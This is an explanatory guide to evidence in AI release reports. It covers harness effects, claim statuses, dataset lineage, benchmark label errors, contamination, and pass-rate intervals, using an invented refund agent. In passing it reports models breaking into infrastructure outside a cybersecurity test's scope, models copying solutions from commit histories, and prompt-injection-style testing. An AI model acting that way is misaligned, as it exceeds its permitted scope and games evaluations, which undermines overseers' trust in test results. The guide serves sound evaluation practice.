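# Release reports for AI systems: dataset lineage, pass rates, security tests, human review and stale evidence

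## What a release report has to show

In a release report, an organisation sets out the evidence that an AI system, or a new version of one, is ready for use. Most of the evidence comes from tests. Whoever has the authority to release the system reads the report before deciding whether to do so. Organisations need these reports for chatbots and coding assistants, and increasingly for agents, which are systems in which a language model works through a task in several steps and acts through tools such as a payment service or a customer database.

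A hypothetical company has a customer-support agent that can issue refunds, and it wants to replace the agent's language model with a newer one. Its engineers run their usual 200 tests on the new version, 190 pass, and they ask for approval based on the 95% pass rate.

A 95% pass rate with ten failures gives the approver little basis for deciding whether to release a customer support agent. The approver cannot tell whether the engineers tested the whole agent, including the refund tool and its spending limit, or just the new model answering typed questions. The approver also cannot tell which cases they used, or whether those cases resemble the tickets that customers send now. A person may have scored the answers, or a second language model whose scoring nobody has checked. The engineers may have run the tests before last week's rewrite of the agent's instructions. The ten failures could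 be ten curt replies or ten refunds to the wrong people.

### Test cases, suites and gates

A *test case* is one input or task with a rule for deciding whether the system's behaviour passes. For example, Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a case where a frustrated customer wants a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed. A language model then reads the conversation and checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. A team can require every check to pass, or it can weight the checks and accept any total above a threshold. Under the weighted rule, an agent that refunded $150 might still pass by scoring well on empathy and clarity, so a pass rate means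 little unless the report also gives the scoring rule.

The guide also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its *outcome*, the state of the world when the run ends. An agent can tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the database has no reservation. Similarly, a team that scores only a refund agent's final reply will not know whether the agent sent the money or who received it.

An *evaluation suite* is a versioned collection of test cases with its scoring rules. The *pass rate* is the share of cases that pass, or the share of attempts if the team runs each case several times, and the report must say which. A *judge* is a language model that scores another system's outputs, like the empathy checker above. The *baseline* is the version now in use, and the *candidate* is the version proposed for release. A *regression* occurs when the candidate does worse than the baseline on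 something that matters. If the old refund agent passed 196 of the same 200 cases, its pass rate was 98%, three percentage points above the candidate's 95%.

A *release gate* is a written rule for deciding, from the evidence, what happens to a release candidate. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) has three possible outcomes: promote, hold or roll back. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) also distinguishes a bad result from a missing one. If a gate responds only to bad results, a test that nobody ran has the same effect as a test the candidate passed.

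### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to test

The company will release a *configured system*, which is a model together with the prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards it runs with. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) builds a framework for release decisions on this term. The configuration matters because the cost of a mistaken refund depends on what the agent is allowed to do and which safeguards could stop the mistake before the payment goes through.

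Engineers call most of what surrounds the model its *harness* or *scaffold*. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide it into eight parts that a record should describe: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing (technical limits on what the agent's code can reach), permissions, checks and logs, and the handling of retries and time limits. They list permissions and sandboxing separately because either can fail while the other works. For example, an agent in a secure sandbox can still pay out money it had no authority to pay. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they call it a hypothesis that the list extends to other kinds of agent, though a refund agent has most of the same parts.

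Changing the harness can move a score more than changing the model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under one standard harness. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six models under the standard harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a larger relative difference, with the same model scoring 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another, but that test had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first harness and six in the second.

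The effect varies a good deal between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where the interval ran from almost zero to 0.58. The paper advises people who rank models to test across several scaffolds. A release team has an easier job because it intends to ship one particular combination of model and scaffold, so it can treat the scaffold as part of what it measures. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that people read an agent's score as a fact about the model, about the field's progress or about the agent they mean to deploy, and that only the last reading is well defined.

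Safety results also depend on the harness. Gertler and colleagues relay a preliminary finding from OpenAI about its models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the scope of a cybersecurity test. The measured tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the models run with the production harness and system prompt instead of OpenAI's research setup. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from one evaluation, so it shouldn't be applied to other systems. Here the research setup made the models look worse than the product. A test can also make a model look safer than the product, for example when a team tests it without the refund tool that it could misuse in the product.

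A supplier's test score may not hold for a company's use of the model, but this is often easy to miss because both refer to what they tested or use as "the model". Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the steps from benchmark answers to the output of an application with tools, then to the work after human review, then to the consequences. Good evidence for one step does not automatically support the next, even when every study is sound. Sellers of legal-research software once advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) based on how they were designed, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

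A release report should give a precise description of the tested system and the test conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks for the model, its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness and the safeguards, along with the budget of turns, tokens and attempts. OpenAI wrote the list for outside evaluators of the most capable models, but a release report on a refund agent needs the same details.

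### Result, assessment and decision

Srivastava separates three records. The *test result* holds the counts, the denominators, the intervals around the rates and the traces of what the system did. The *evidence assessment* gives each claim a status and the reasons for it. The *deployment decision* states what the organisation will do and on whose authority. In the invented company, one request combined all three. "190 of 200 passed" is a result, "the agent handles refunds reliably" is an assessment, and "approve it" is a decision. A reader may accept the count but dispute the assessment, or accept both and still refuse the release. OpenAI's glossary draws part of the same distinction, defining an evaluation as a particular test and an assessment as the broader judgment about what the evidence supports.

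The assessment gives every material claim exactly one of four statuses:

- *Supported within stated bounds*: the evidence is adequate, but only for the population, versions, period and conditions that the record names.
- *Refuted*: admissible evidence shows a breach of something the claim requires.
- *Unresolved*: the evidence is missing, too thin, too imprecise, of doubtful validity or not independent enough.
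- *Not applicable*: someone has written down a reason, open to review, why the claim does not arise for this system.

"Unresolved" is especially useful because a scheme with only pass and fail has no place for a test that nobody ran, or one that ran on too few cases. Under deadline, people tend to record such tests as passes. Reynolds derives nearly the same set of statuses (supported, defeated, unresolved) from the theory of educational testing, and wants each status to come with a statement of its limits.

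Srivastava, an independent researcher, proposed R-BED and acknowledges that nobody has tested it in use. The paper's one worked example is invented, and its seven hypotheses about the method's benefits are untested. One of them sets a low standard, that trained reviewers who read the same record will agree on its statuses more often than by chance. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The case for borrowing the three records and four statuses is therefore a modest one, that they are clear, take little effort to use, and make it harder to mistake a count for a decision.

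### Turning "ready" into claims

A test can show whether a system stays within an observable boundary, but no test can show that it is "ready". Srivastava calls a statement of such a boundary a system claim. Some claims are categorical, so a single violation refutes them, while others set a maximum rate.

A team can find its claims by listing what the agent may do, what it must never do and which harms could follow. The refund agent in R-BED may answer policy questions, read the logged-in customer's account and, after approval, start a refund up to a limit. It must not refund more than the limit, open another customer's data, or call a tool because of instructions in a retrieved document. Each prohibition and each task the agent has to do well becomes a claim. Here are two usable claims and two unusable ones.

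| Proposed claim | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|
| A server-side check rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model outputs. When testers force such requests, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share that go through is at most 10%. | Yes. It names the mechanism, the event to count and the limit. |
| On refund requests, the candidate's error rate is below 5% and less than one percentage point above the baseline's. | Yes, once the team has named the suite and the scoring rule. |
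| The agent handles refunds safely. | No. Nobody can say which observation would refute it. |
| The new model does well on our suite, at around 95%. | No. The team wrote it after seeing the result, and no result would count against it. |

The first claim follows R-BED. The second takes its form from *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai et al., 2017), which suggests setting both an absolute limit and a limit on the change since the last release, and applying both to important slices of the data. The paper's example is a model whose overall accuracy rises by 1% while its accuracy for one country drops by half.

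Srivastava sets the 10% limit on over-limit refunds for a restricted pilot in which a person still approves refunds. The limit applies to forced attempts, which ordinary customers would rarely produce. A general release would need a far lower limit. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, likewise rejects any single success target for all uses. It recommends first setting hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, and then pursuing usefulness only within those caps.

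The team has to fix each threshold before it runs the test. Suppose the invented company uses its ten failures in 200 to test a claim about the failure rate. The exact two-sided 95% interval for that rate has an upper bound of about 9%. R-BED counts a rate claim as supported only if this bound is at or below the threshold, so the claim is supported against a threshold of 10% but unresolved against one of 5%, even though the observed rate is exactly 5%. Engineers who see the 9% before setting a threshold will be tempted to choose 10% so that the claim is supported.

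The threshold also determines how much testing the claim requires. By Srivastava's figures, supporting a failure rate limit of 10% at 95% confidence takes 29 independent trials with no failures, while a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. A suite of 200 cases cannot support the stricter claim even if the agent passes them all, which is better to know before testing starts.

Claims of this sort can show whether the system breaks its rules, but not whether the rules themselves cause harm. For example, an agent may faithfully apply a refund policy that treats some customers badly. Srivastava considers this a separate path to harm, which needs evidence about what happens to customers when the agent behaves as intended.

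### Two earlier formats

Release reports of this kind have two well-known predecessors. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck and colleagues at Google, lists 28 tests in four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. The tests are mainly for supervised systems that retrain continuously, such as predictors of ad clicks. Because teams earn points for running tests, the score describes their habits better than it describes any one release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model, with its intended uses, its evaluation data and its results for different groups of people. The card follows a separate review that has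 already found the benefits greater than the risks, and its suggested sections have no entry for tools, permissions or spending limits. Most developers of agents have not publicly filled that gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found agent-specific system cards for only four of them and no internal safety results for 25.

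## Recording where the test cases come from

Some of the invented company's 200 test cases may have the wrong expected answer, and an engineer may have copied others into the agent's instructions as worked examples. To find these cases, the team needs the suite's *dataset lineage*, the record of where each case came from, who labelled and changed it, and who or what has seen it.

### One case, field by field

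Here is a record for a single invented case from the refund agent's suite.

| Field | Entry | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Source, date, licence | Support ticket, 14 August 2026. Company data, internal testing only | Testing on requests customers no longer send, or on data the team may not use |
| Author | A customer wrote the request. An engineer wrote the later turns | Treating an imagined conversation as real traffic |
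| Label and labeller | "Refuse: $140 is over the $100 limit. Offer escalation." Support lead, applying refund policy 7 | A wrong or outdated expected answer |
| Edits and filters | Name, email and order number replaced. Kept because the old agent failed it | An edit that broke the task, or a suite that someone selected to be hard |
| Split | Test only | Tuning the agent on the cases that later supply its score |
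| Version and hash | Suite 3.1, with a hash of the case file | A silent change between two runs |
| Exposure | Two engineers read the old agent's failure on 2 October, then rewrote the refund instructions. Not in the prompt or fine-tuning data. Supplier's training data unknown | A pass that reflects memory or tuning |

The split and exposure entries conflict. The case is reserved for testing, but the engineers have already used it to improve the agent. A pass would show that the rewrite worked on this ticket, but it would be weak evidence about the next one. The case now belongs in the development set. The "unknown" at the end is also useful, because a blank could mean that nobody asked.

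A split takes little effort to document. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tests systems that route customer-support tickets, using two public datasets of 28,587 and 47,837 tickets. The harness divides each dataset into training, validation and test portions (80%, 10% and 10%) and takes a frozen regression suite from the test portion. A manifest, a small file kept with the data, records the random seed, the counts and the source address. These entries help others rebuild the split, but they don't show who labelled the tickets or whether any models had already trained on them, which is a real possibility with public data.

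A content hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. Comparing hashes can show that a dataset's reference answers have changed, but not whether the original answers were right. Public datasets can change while keeping the same name. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited a benchmark whose maintainers updated the reference answers on October 29, 2025. The audit used the August 20 version of the answers and links to that exact copy, so readers can still check its findings.

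Case identifiers need checking too. *AGO AI Quality Gate* tested its judge on 1,200 cases, 100 from each of 12 public datasets. Audits committed to in advance found two defects. A bug was silently capping the number of documents that reached the judge, and some cases from different datasets had the same identifier. Because of the duplicate identifiers, the first full test had to be aborted and its partial results discarded. Bugs like these are dangerous because the judge still returns a score. A judge that never received the supporting document may mark a sound answer as unsupported. The AGO pipeline also stored judge responses by case, so a shared identifier could have given one case another's score. Comparing the number of distinct identifiers with the number of cases, and the number of documents sent to the judge with the number on record, would catch both defects.

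Two published formats cover much of the lineage record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer by hand. The questions cover how and when the creators collected the data, what they filtered out, whether they kept the raw version, which errors they know of, and whether the people in the data consented and can withdraw. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions. They opposed automating datasheets because they wanted creators to stop and think.

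Teams can record where test cases come from in Croissant, a machine-readable format from the AI consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a licence, a creator and a publication date, and recommends a version number and file hashes. It also lets a dataset's creators record which person or program produced each label. According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata, though that count doesn't show how complete the metadata is. Exposure is not a required field, so a team has to add it.

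### Four sources of cases

| Source | What it represents | How it goes wrong | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | A task that many teams have measured | Models may have trained on it, and it may not resemble the company's work | Someone else collected the data, so check licence and consent |
| Production traces | What users asked the current system | No correct answer attached. Customers who gave up are missing | Names, account details and secrets |
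| Expert-written cases | Rules and rare dangers that someone thought to test | Few and costly, and limited by the expert's idea of a customer | Low, if the details are invented |
| Model-generated cases | Variations on a description that someone wrote | Repetition, unrealistic wording, copied benchmark questions | Low, unless the generator worked from real tickets |

A refund agent probably needs test cases from at least two of these sources. Traces supply the ordinary requests, but an attempt to extract a $5,000 refund may never appear in them, so someone has to write that case. The team then chooses the mix of cases, and the mix no longer reflects traffic, which is a good reason to report results by source.

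Traces need the most privacy work. *AGO AI Quality Gate* describes a pipeline that detects and removes personal data and secrets before a trace can become a test case. The pipeline does not run the gate while a blocking privacy finding remains open. Maiorano replaces ticket identifiers with hashes in the system's logs, and can also leave out the customer's text. Hashing the identifier alone would not be enough, since customers often sign their messages. Removing personal data can break a test case. If the redaction software gives a customer one invented name in the message and another in the account record, an agent that correctly refuses to confirm the customer's identity will fail the test. The record therefore lists redaction as an edit.

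Synthetic tickets avoid most of the privacy problem, and Maiorano also wanted them in order to avoid non-commercial licences. The generator fixes each ticket's queue, priority and escalation label by rule. It then writes the text either from templates alone or with a language model that adds variety. Filters remove duplicates and tickets that break the format or the policy. Maiorano compared the two methods:

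| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 4,000 | 500 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.0036 | 0.0898 |
| Share of unique summaries | 7.0% | 39.6% |
| Departures from the planned mix | 0 | 1 |
| Quality score | 1.0000 | 0.9936 |

The language model's tickets look far more varied, but the template sample was eight times larger, and both diversity measures tend to fall as a sample grows and starts to repeat itself. The templates produced more unique summaries, about 278 compared with the model's 198. Maiorano also warns against treating the comparison as a ranking.

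The table does show that 4,000 tickets can contain far fewer than 4,000 different tests. The templates received a perfect quality score even though only 7% of their summaries were unique, because the score measures how closely the tickets match the planned mix of categories. It doesn't measure whether a customer would write such a ticket. The paper includes no human validation study, and Maiorano recommends synthetic cases only as a complement to real ones.

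A generated test case may not be new. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) presents a collection of 159.6 million synthetic documents and reports 17 in which the generating model repeated questions from two well-known benchmarks word for word. That share is tiny, but in a suite of 200 cases, even a few copies would matter.

### Errors in the answer key

Some widely used benchmarks have wrong answers in a large share of their cases. Jin and Zhu examined two that test whether a system can turn a plain-English question into a database query. They found errors in 263 of the 498 cases in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow cases that have public answers (62.8%). Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 cases in total. An AI agent first flagged suspect cases by running queries against the database. Two people then checked each flagged case independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. The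 reviewers also searched other cases for similar errors.

The most common type of error came from misunderstanding the database. Simpler errors included a reference query that swapped latitude and longitude, and another that counted kindergarten pupils in a question about grades 1 to 12. The totals also include ambiguous questions, which some people would not call label errors. In seven Spider cases, for example, a system could pass only by deleting quotation marks, which the question never mentioned.

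To measure the effect, the team corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD cases, 48 of which needed changes, and reran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Others moved by as many as nine places. Each case is worth one percentage point, so some of the smaller moves may be noise. Some corrections also made the question clearer, which changed the task as well as the answer.

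Wrong labels distort scores in both directions. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's failures into passes and 8.0 of its passes into failures. Some systems had been marked correct for making the same mistake as the annotator. The invented company's engineers should therefore recheck a sample of the 190 passes as well as the ten failures, because rechecking only the failures can only raise the pass rate.

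Careful preparation does not reliably prevent these errors. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks before OpenAI selected the final set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not specified in the task description.

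OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Zhang and colleagues used for their harness comparison. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An agent pipeline with a final human judgment counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Both looked only at tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken tasks the filter overlooked.

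By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10.3 points must come from broken ones. Models can pass some of the broken tasks because the tests are too weak to reject an incomplete fix.

### Contamination

*Contamination* occurs when test material reaches a model's training data. A model that has seen a question and its answer may pass without being able to solve a similar question. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description.

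Developers usually check for contamination with an overlap search, which looks in the training data for short runs of text that also occur in the test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, matched runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words), gave rare runs more weight, and removed any document that scored 0.85 or higher. The paper acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. For the same reason, *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training collection translated into 36 languages, searched the English originals before translating them.

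A looser search for test questions in training data produces more false positives. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports removing 17.41% of one multilingual dataset, most of it false positives. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) reports that most of the sampled removals at permissive thresholds were not contamination. Many problems in the data came from shared templates, so a training problem could closely resemble a test question without being the same problem.

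Developers can send doubtful matches between test questions and training data to a reviewer, either a person or a model. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a theorem-proving model, automatically removed only exact matches and left near matches for people to check. It found 29 of its 2,137 test problems in the training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) sent candidates to a judge model if they were close enough to a test question in wording or meaning.

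Removing test cases from the training data can also fail, so a second search after training is useful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a safety filter, reports that such a search found 21.3% overlap with one benchmark, even though that benchmark had been on the list for removal.

A larger problem with overlap searches is that they miss training items that call for the same solution as a test question but are worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such items in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces and for every exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. When they reproduced published decontamination methods, no single method removed more than 6.5% of these pairs. Ordinary filtering had also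 missed word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

Whether the reworded items count as contamination is debatable. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any other function that does the same job counts as a duplicate, but a programmer who practised on such functions would have learned something useful.

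The team's training experiments give a stronger reason for concern. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen, but stayed flat on a related benchmark. Even when the copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the team's estimate of the duplication rate in real training data, accuracy on the unseen questions rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between benchmarks, and Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related one, so its flat score there is weak evidence that the gain was limited to MuSR. But if the result holds up, withholding half of a benchmark is a poor check for contamination, because a team comparing the two halves of MuSR would have found no gap and wrongly concluded that the score was clean.

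Test authors can also put a unique marker string, often called a canary, in their files so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends this along with password protection. The filter works only if developers apply it, and it misses copies that lack the string, such as a forum post that quotes a question without the marker.

People without access to the training data have to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods on models deliberately exposed to half of a benchmark's questions. It reports that reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, conceals the contamination. Finding no signs is therefore not good evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

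Newly written private cases offer better protection, since a model cannot have trained on text that did not exist when it was trained. OpenAI cites the benchmark GDPval, for which experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, but concedes that this takes a lot of resources. New cases can still closely resemble old ones, and the protection weakens with use. Each run on a hosted model sends the cases to the supplier, and each failure an engineer reads may influence the next prompt.

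The answer can also leak during the test. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The refund agent would have the same advantage if its test database included notes on how each ticket was resolved.

A company that buys its model usually cannot search the supplier's training data for test cases, but it controls the agent's instructions, fine-tuning examples and retrieved documents, and can search those. Test cases from a private suite of support tickets are also more likely to have leaked there than into the training data.

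### Fixed and growing suites

A fixed suite lets the team compare releases, but engineers learn its cases and customers start asking about other things. Adding cases can cover each new kind of failure, but it makes pass rates harder to compare over time. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, for example, pass rates fell over 38 runs as the suite grew.

The remedy is to keep a core set of cases unchanged, run the baseline and the candidate on both the core and the new cases, and report the results side by side. Suppose the invented company adds 50 cases to its original 200, all from tickets that the old agent handled badly.

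| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged core (200 cases) | 196 (98.0%) | 190 (95.0%) |
| New cases (50) | 20 (40.0%) | 40 (80.0%) |
| Whole suite (250) | 216 (86.4%) | 230 (92.0%) |

On the whole suite, the candidate appears to be 5.6 percentage points better than the baseline, which hides its regression on the core. If the team instead compared the candidate's 92.0% with the baseline's old score of 98.0%, the candidate would appear to be six points worse, mostly because the test had become harder. Separate rows for the core and new cases avoid both mistakes. But the 40-point gain on the new cases overstates the candidate's improvement, because the engineers chose those cases from the old agent's failures, and almost any replacement would look good on them.

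When the core has to change, for instance because someone finds a wrong label, it needs a new version number. The team should then rescore both the baseline and the candidate, since correcting one label can change both scores.

A version number alone is not enough to identify the test cases in a suite that takes in new tickets every day. Under MLCommons' specification, the maintainers of such a "live" dataset should not raise its version number just because they have added data, so two release reports could cite the same version but be based on different test cases. To prevent this, the team should take a *snapshot* for each release, a frozen copy with its own hash, and cite it in the report.

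## Reporting pass rates

Two careful teams can compute different pass rates from the same run. Suppose the refund agent attempts 200 cases, passes 170, fails 10 and runs out of time on the other 20. Leaving out the timeouts gives a pass rate of 170 out of 180, or 94.4%, while counting them as failures gives 170 out of 200, or 85.0%.

### Choosing the denominator

The 94.4% pass rate leaves out the 20 cases that timed out, so it holds for the whole suite only if those cases would have passed at the same rate as the finished ones. They probably wouldn't have, since long, complicated conversations are the most likely to run out of time.

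How to count the 20 timed-out runs depends on why they timed out. If the agent was too slow, they are failures, because a customer would have had no answer either. If a network fault in the test equipment cut them short, their results are unknown, and the team should repeat them or report a range, from 85.0% if all 20 would have failed to 95.0% if all 20 would have passed.

The team should write the counting rule before the run, as it does with thresholds. This one would do for the refund agent:

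| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeded a time limit that also applies in production | Failure |
| The agent crashed or sent a tool malformed input | Failure |
| The agent refused the request | Pass if the expected answer is a refusal, otherwise failure |
| A fault in the test equipment stopped the run | Repeat once, then count as missing |
| The judge returned no usable score | Missing until someone scores the saved transcript |
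| Nobody ran the case | Missing |
| The case does not apply to this system | Remove it before the run and write down why |

The pass rate is the number of passed cases divided by the number of planned cases, including missing ones. If the report gives the planned, passed, failed and missing counts, readers who prefer a different denominator can calculate their own rate.

Judge errors need particular care because software can easily record them as scores. The gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* accepts scores between 0 and 1, allowing a rounding error of 0.01. It treats anything else as a judge error, flags the metric and sends the case to a person. Recording a zero instead would make the judge's malfunction look like a terrible answer from the agent. Lowering a score of 7 to 1 would be worse, because the malfunction would count as a pass.

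Retries can unintentionally inflate a pass rate. If an agent passes 90% of attempts and the engineers rerun every failure once, keeping the better result, the agent will appear to pass 99%. The tested agent should still make any retries that the deployed agent makes automatically, such as repeating a failed payment call. Beyond those, the engineers should rerun a case only for a fault outside the agent, and should apply the same rule to the baseline.

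### How far the rate could be off

Another 100 cases of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that 95% of repeated samples should produce a range containing the true rate.

The formula most people learn for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed pass rate on n cases. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve.

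For 97 passes in 100 cases, the 95% normal-approximation (Wald) interval runs from 93.7% to 100.3%, even though a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. For 100 passes in 100 cases, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the true pass rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated suites of 3 to 100 cases with known true pass rates. At 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the formula does worst near the ends. Release candidates tend to have pass rates around 95%, and for a system with a true rate of 95%, the intervals from 100 cases contain that rate only about 88% of the time.

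Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which takes one more line of arithmetic:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 97 passes in 100, the midpoint term is 0.97 + 0.0192 = 0.9892, the term after the ± is 0.0386, and the divisor is 1.0384, so the interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. The familiar formula estimates how much a pass rate would vary if the true rate equalled the observed one. Wilson's interval contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed result. A true rate below 100% can still produce a perfect score, so the interval for 20 passes in 20 is 84% to 100%.

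Passing 97 of 100 cases does not show that the agent passes at least 95% of the time, because the confidence interval extends down to 91.5%. With 100 cases, only a perfect score would show this, since even 99 passes give a lower bound of 94.6%. If the pass rate stayed at 97%, the team would need about 460 cases to raise the lower bound to 95%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the familiar formula but wants new evaluations to have at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for suites with thousands of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A company with 200 cases and a pass rate above 90% should use the Wilson interval.

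The exact interval, which gave the 9% bound for ten failures in 200, is usually somewhat too wide, but that may be acceptable for a safety limit. A Bayesian interval first assumes that every pass rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the counts. For 97 passes in 100, it gives almost the same range as Wilson. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, is a poor choice for small suites because if all 20 tests pass, every resample will also show 20 passes.

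The pass-rate formulas don't apply to scores that are not simple averages, such as F1. A team might use F1 to score an agent that picks out suspicious refund requests. It combines the share of flagged requests that were suspicious with the share of suspicious requests that the agent flagged. Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals for F1 contained the true value about as often as stated, while bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely.

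All these intervals measure only sampling error. Wrong labels, outdated tickets and a judge's mistakes need separate correction.

### When nothing fails

For the rules an agent must never break, the team hopes to see no failures at all, and there is a simple bound for that case. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%. With confidence level c, here 0.95, it works out as

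r = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

The minimum numbers of clean trials quoted earlier come from this formula. They use a one-sided 95% bound, so the entire 5% risk of error is that the true failure rate is higher than the bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so it needs more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, one-sided 95% | Clean trials, two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
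| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

After 29 clean trials, the one-sided bound is 9.8% and the two-sided bound is 11.9%, so the run supports a 10% limit only if the team uses the one-sided bound. One-sided is the natural choice for a claim about a maximum, but the team has to choose before the run and name the choice in the report.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a 1% limit from 299 to 473. With one failure in 29 trials, the one-sided bound rises to about 15%. Engineers who hit a failure on trial 12 cannot discard it and restart the count unless they have changed the system, which makes it a new candidate.

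The trials must also be independent and resemble the use the claim is about. If a team runs one over-limit request 299 times without a failure, it has good evidence about that request and very little about other requests.

### The fixed suite and the wider population

A pass rate of 95% can mean that the agent passes 95% of these 200 cases, or that it would pass 95% of all cases like them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy* in its February 2026 report, AI 800-3. NIST summarises the report in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

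The interval depends on this distinction. If only the 200 cases matter, the only uncertainty is whether the agent would answer the same way on another run. If they represent next month's tickets, the choice of cases adds uncertainty too. The usual interval is suited to next month's tickets but is too wide for the 200 cases alone. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. A release report is nearly always about future customers, so it should give the interval for generalized accuracy.

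NIST also applied a more elaborate method, a generalized linear mixed model, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it needs more assumptions. A company with two versions of one agent has much less data for estimating each case's difficulty, so the simpler methods are probably enough.

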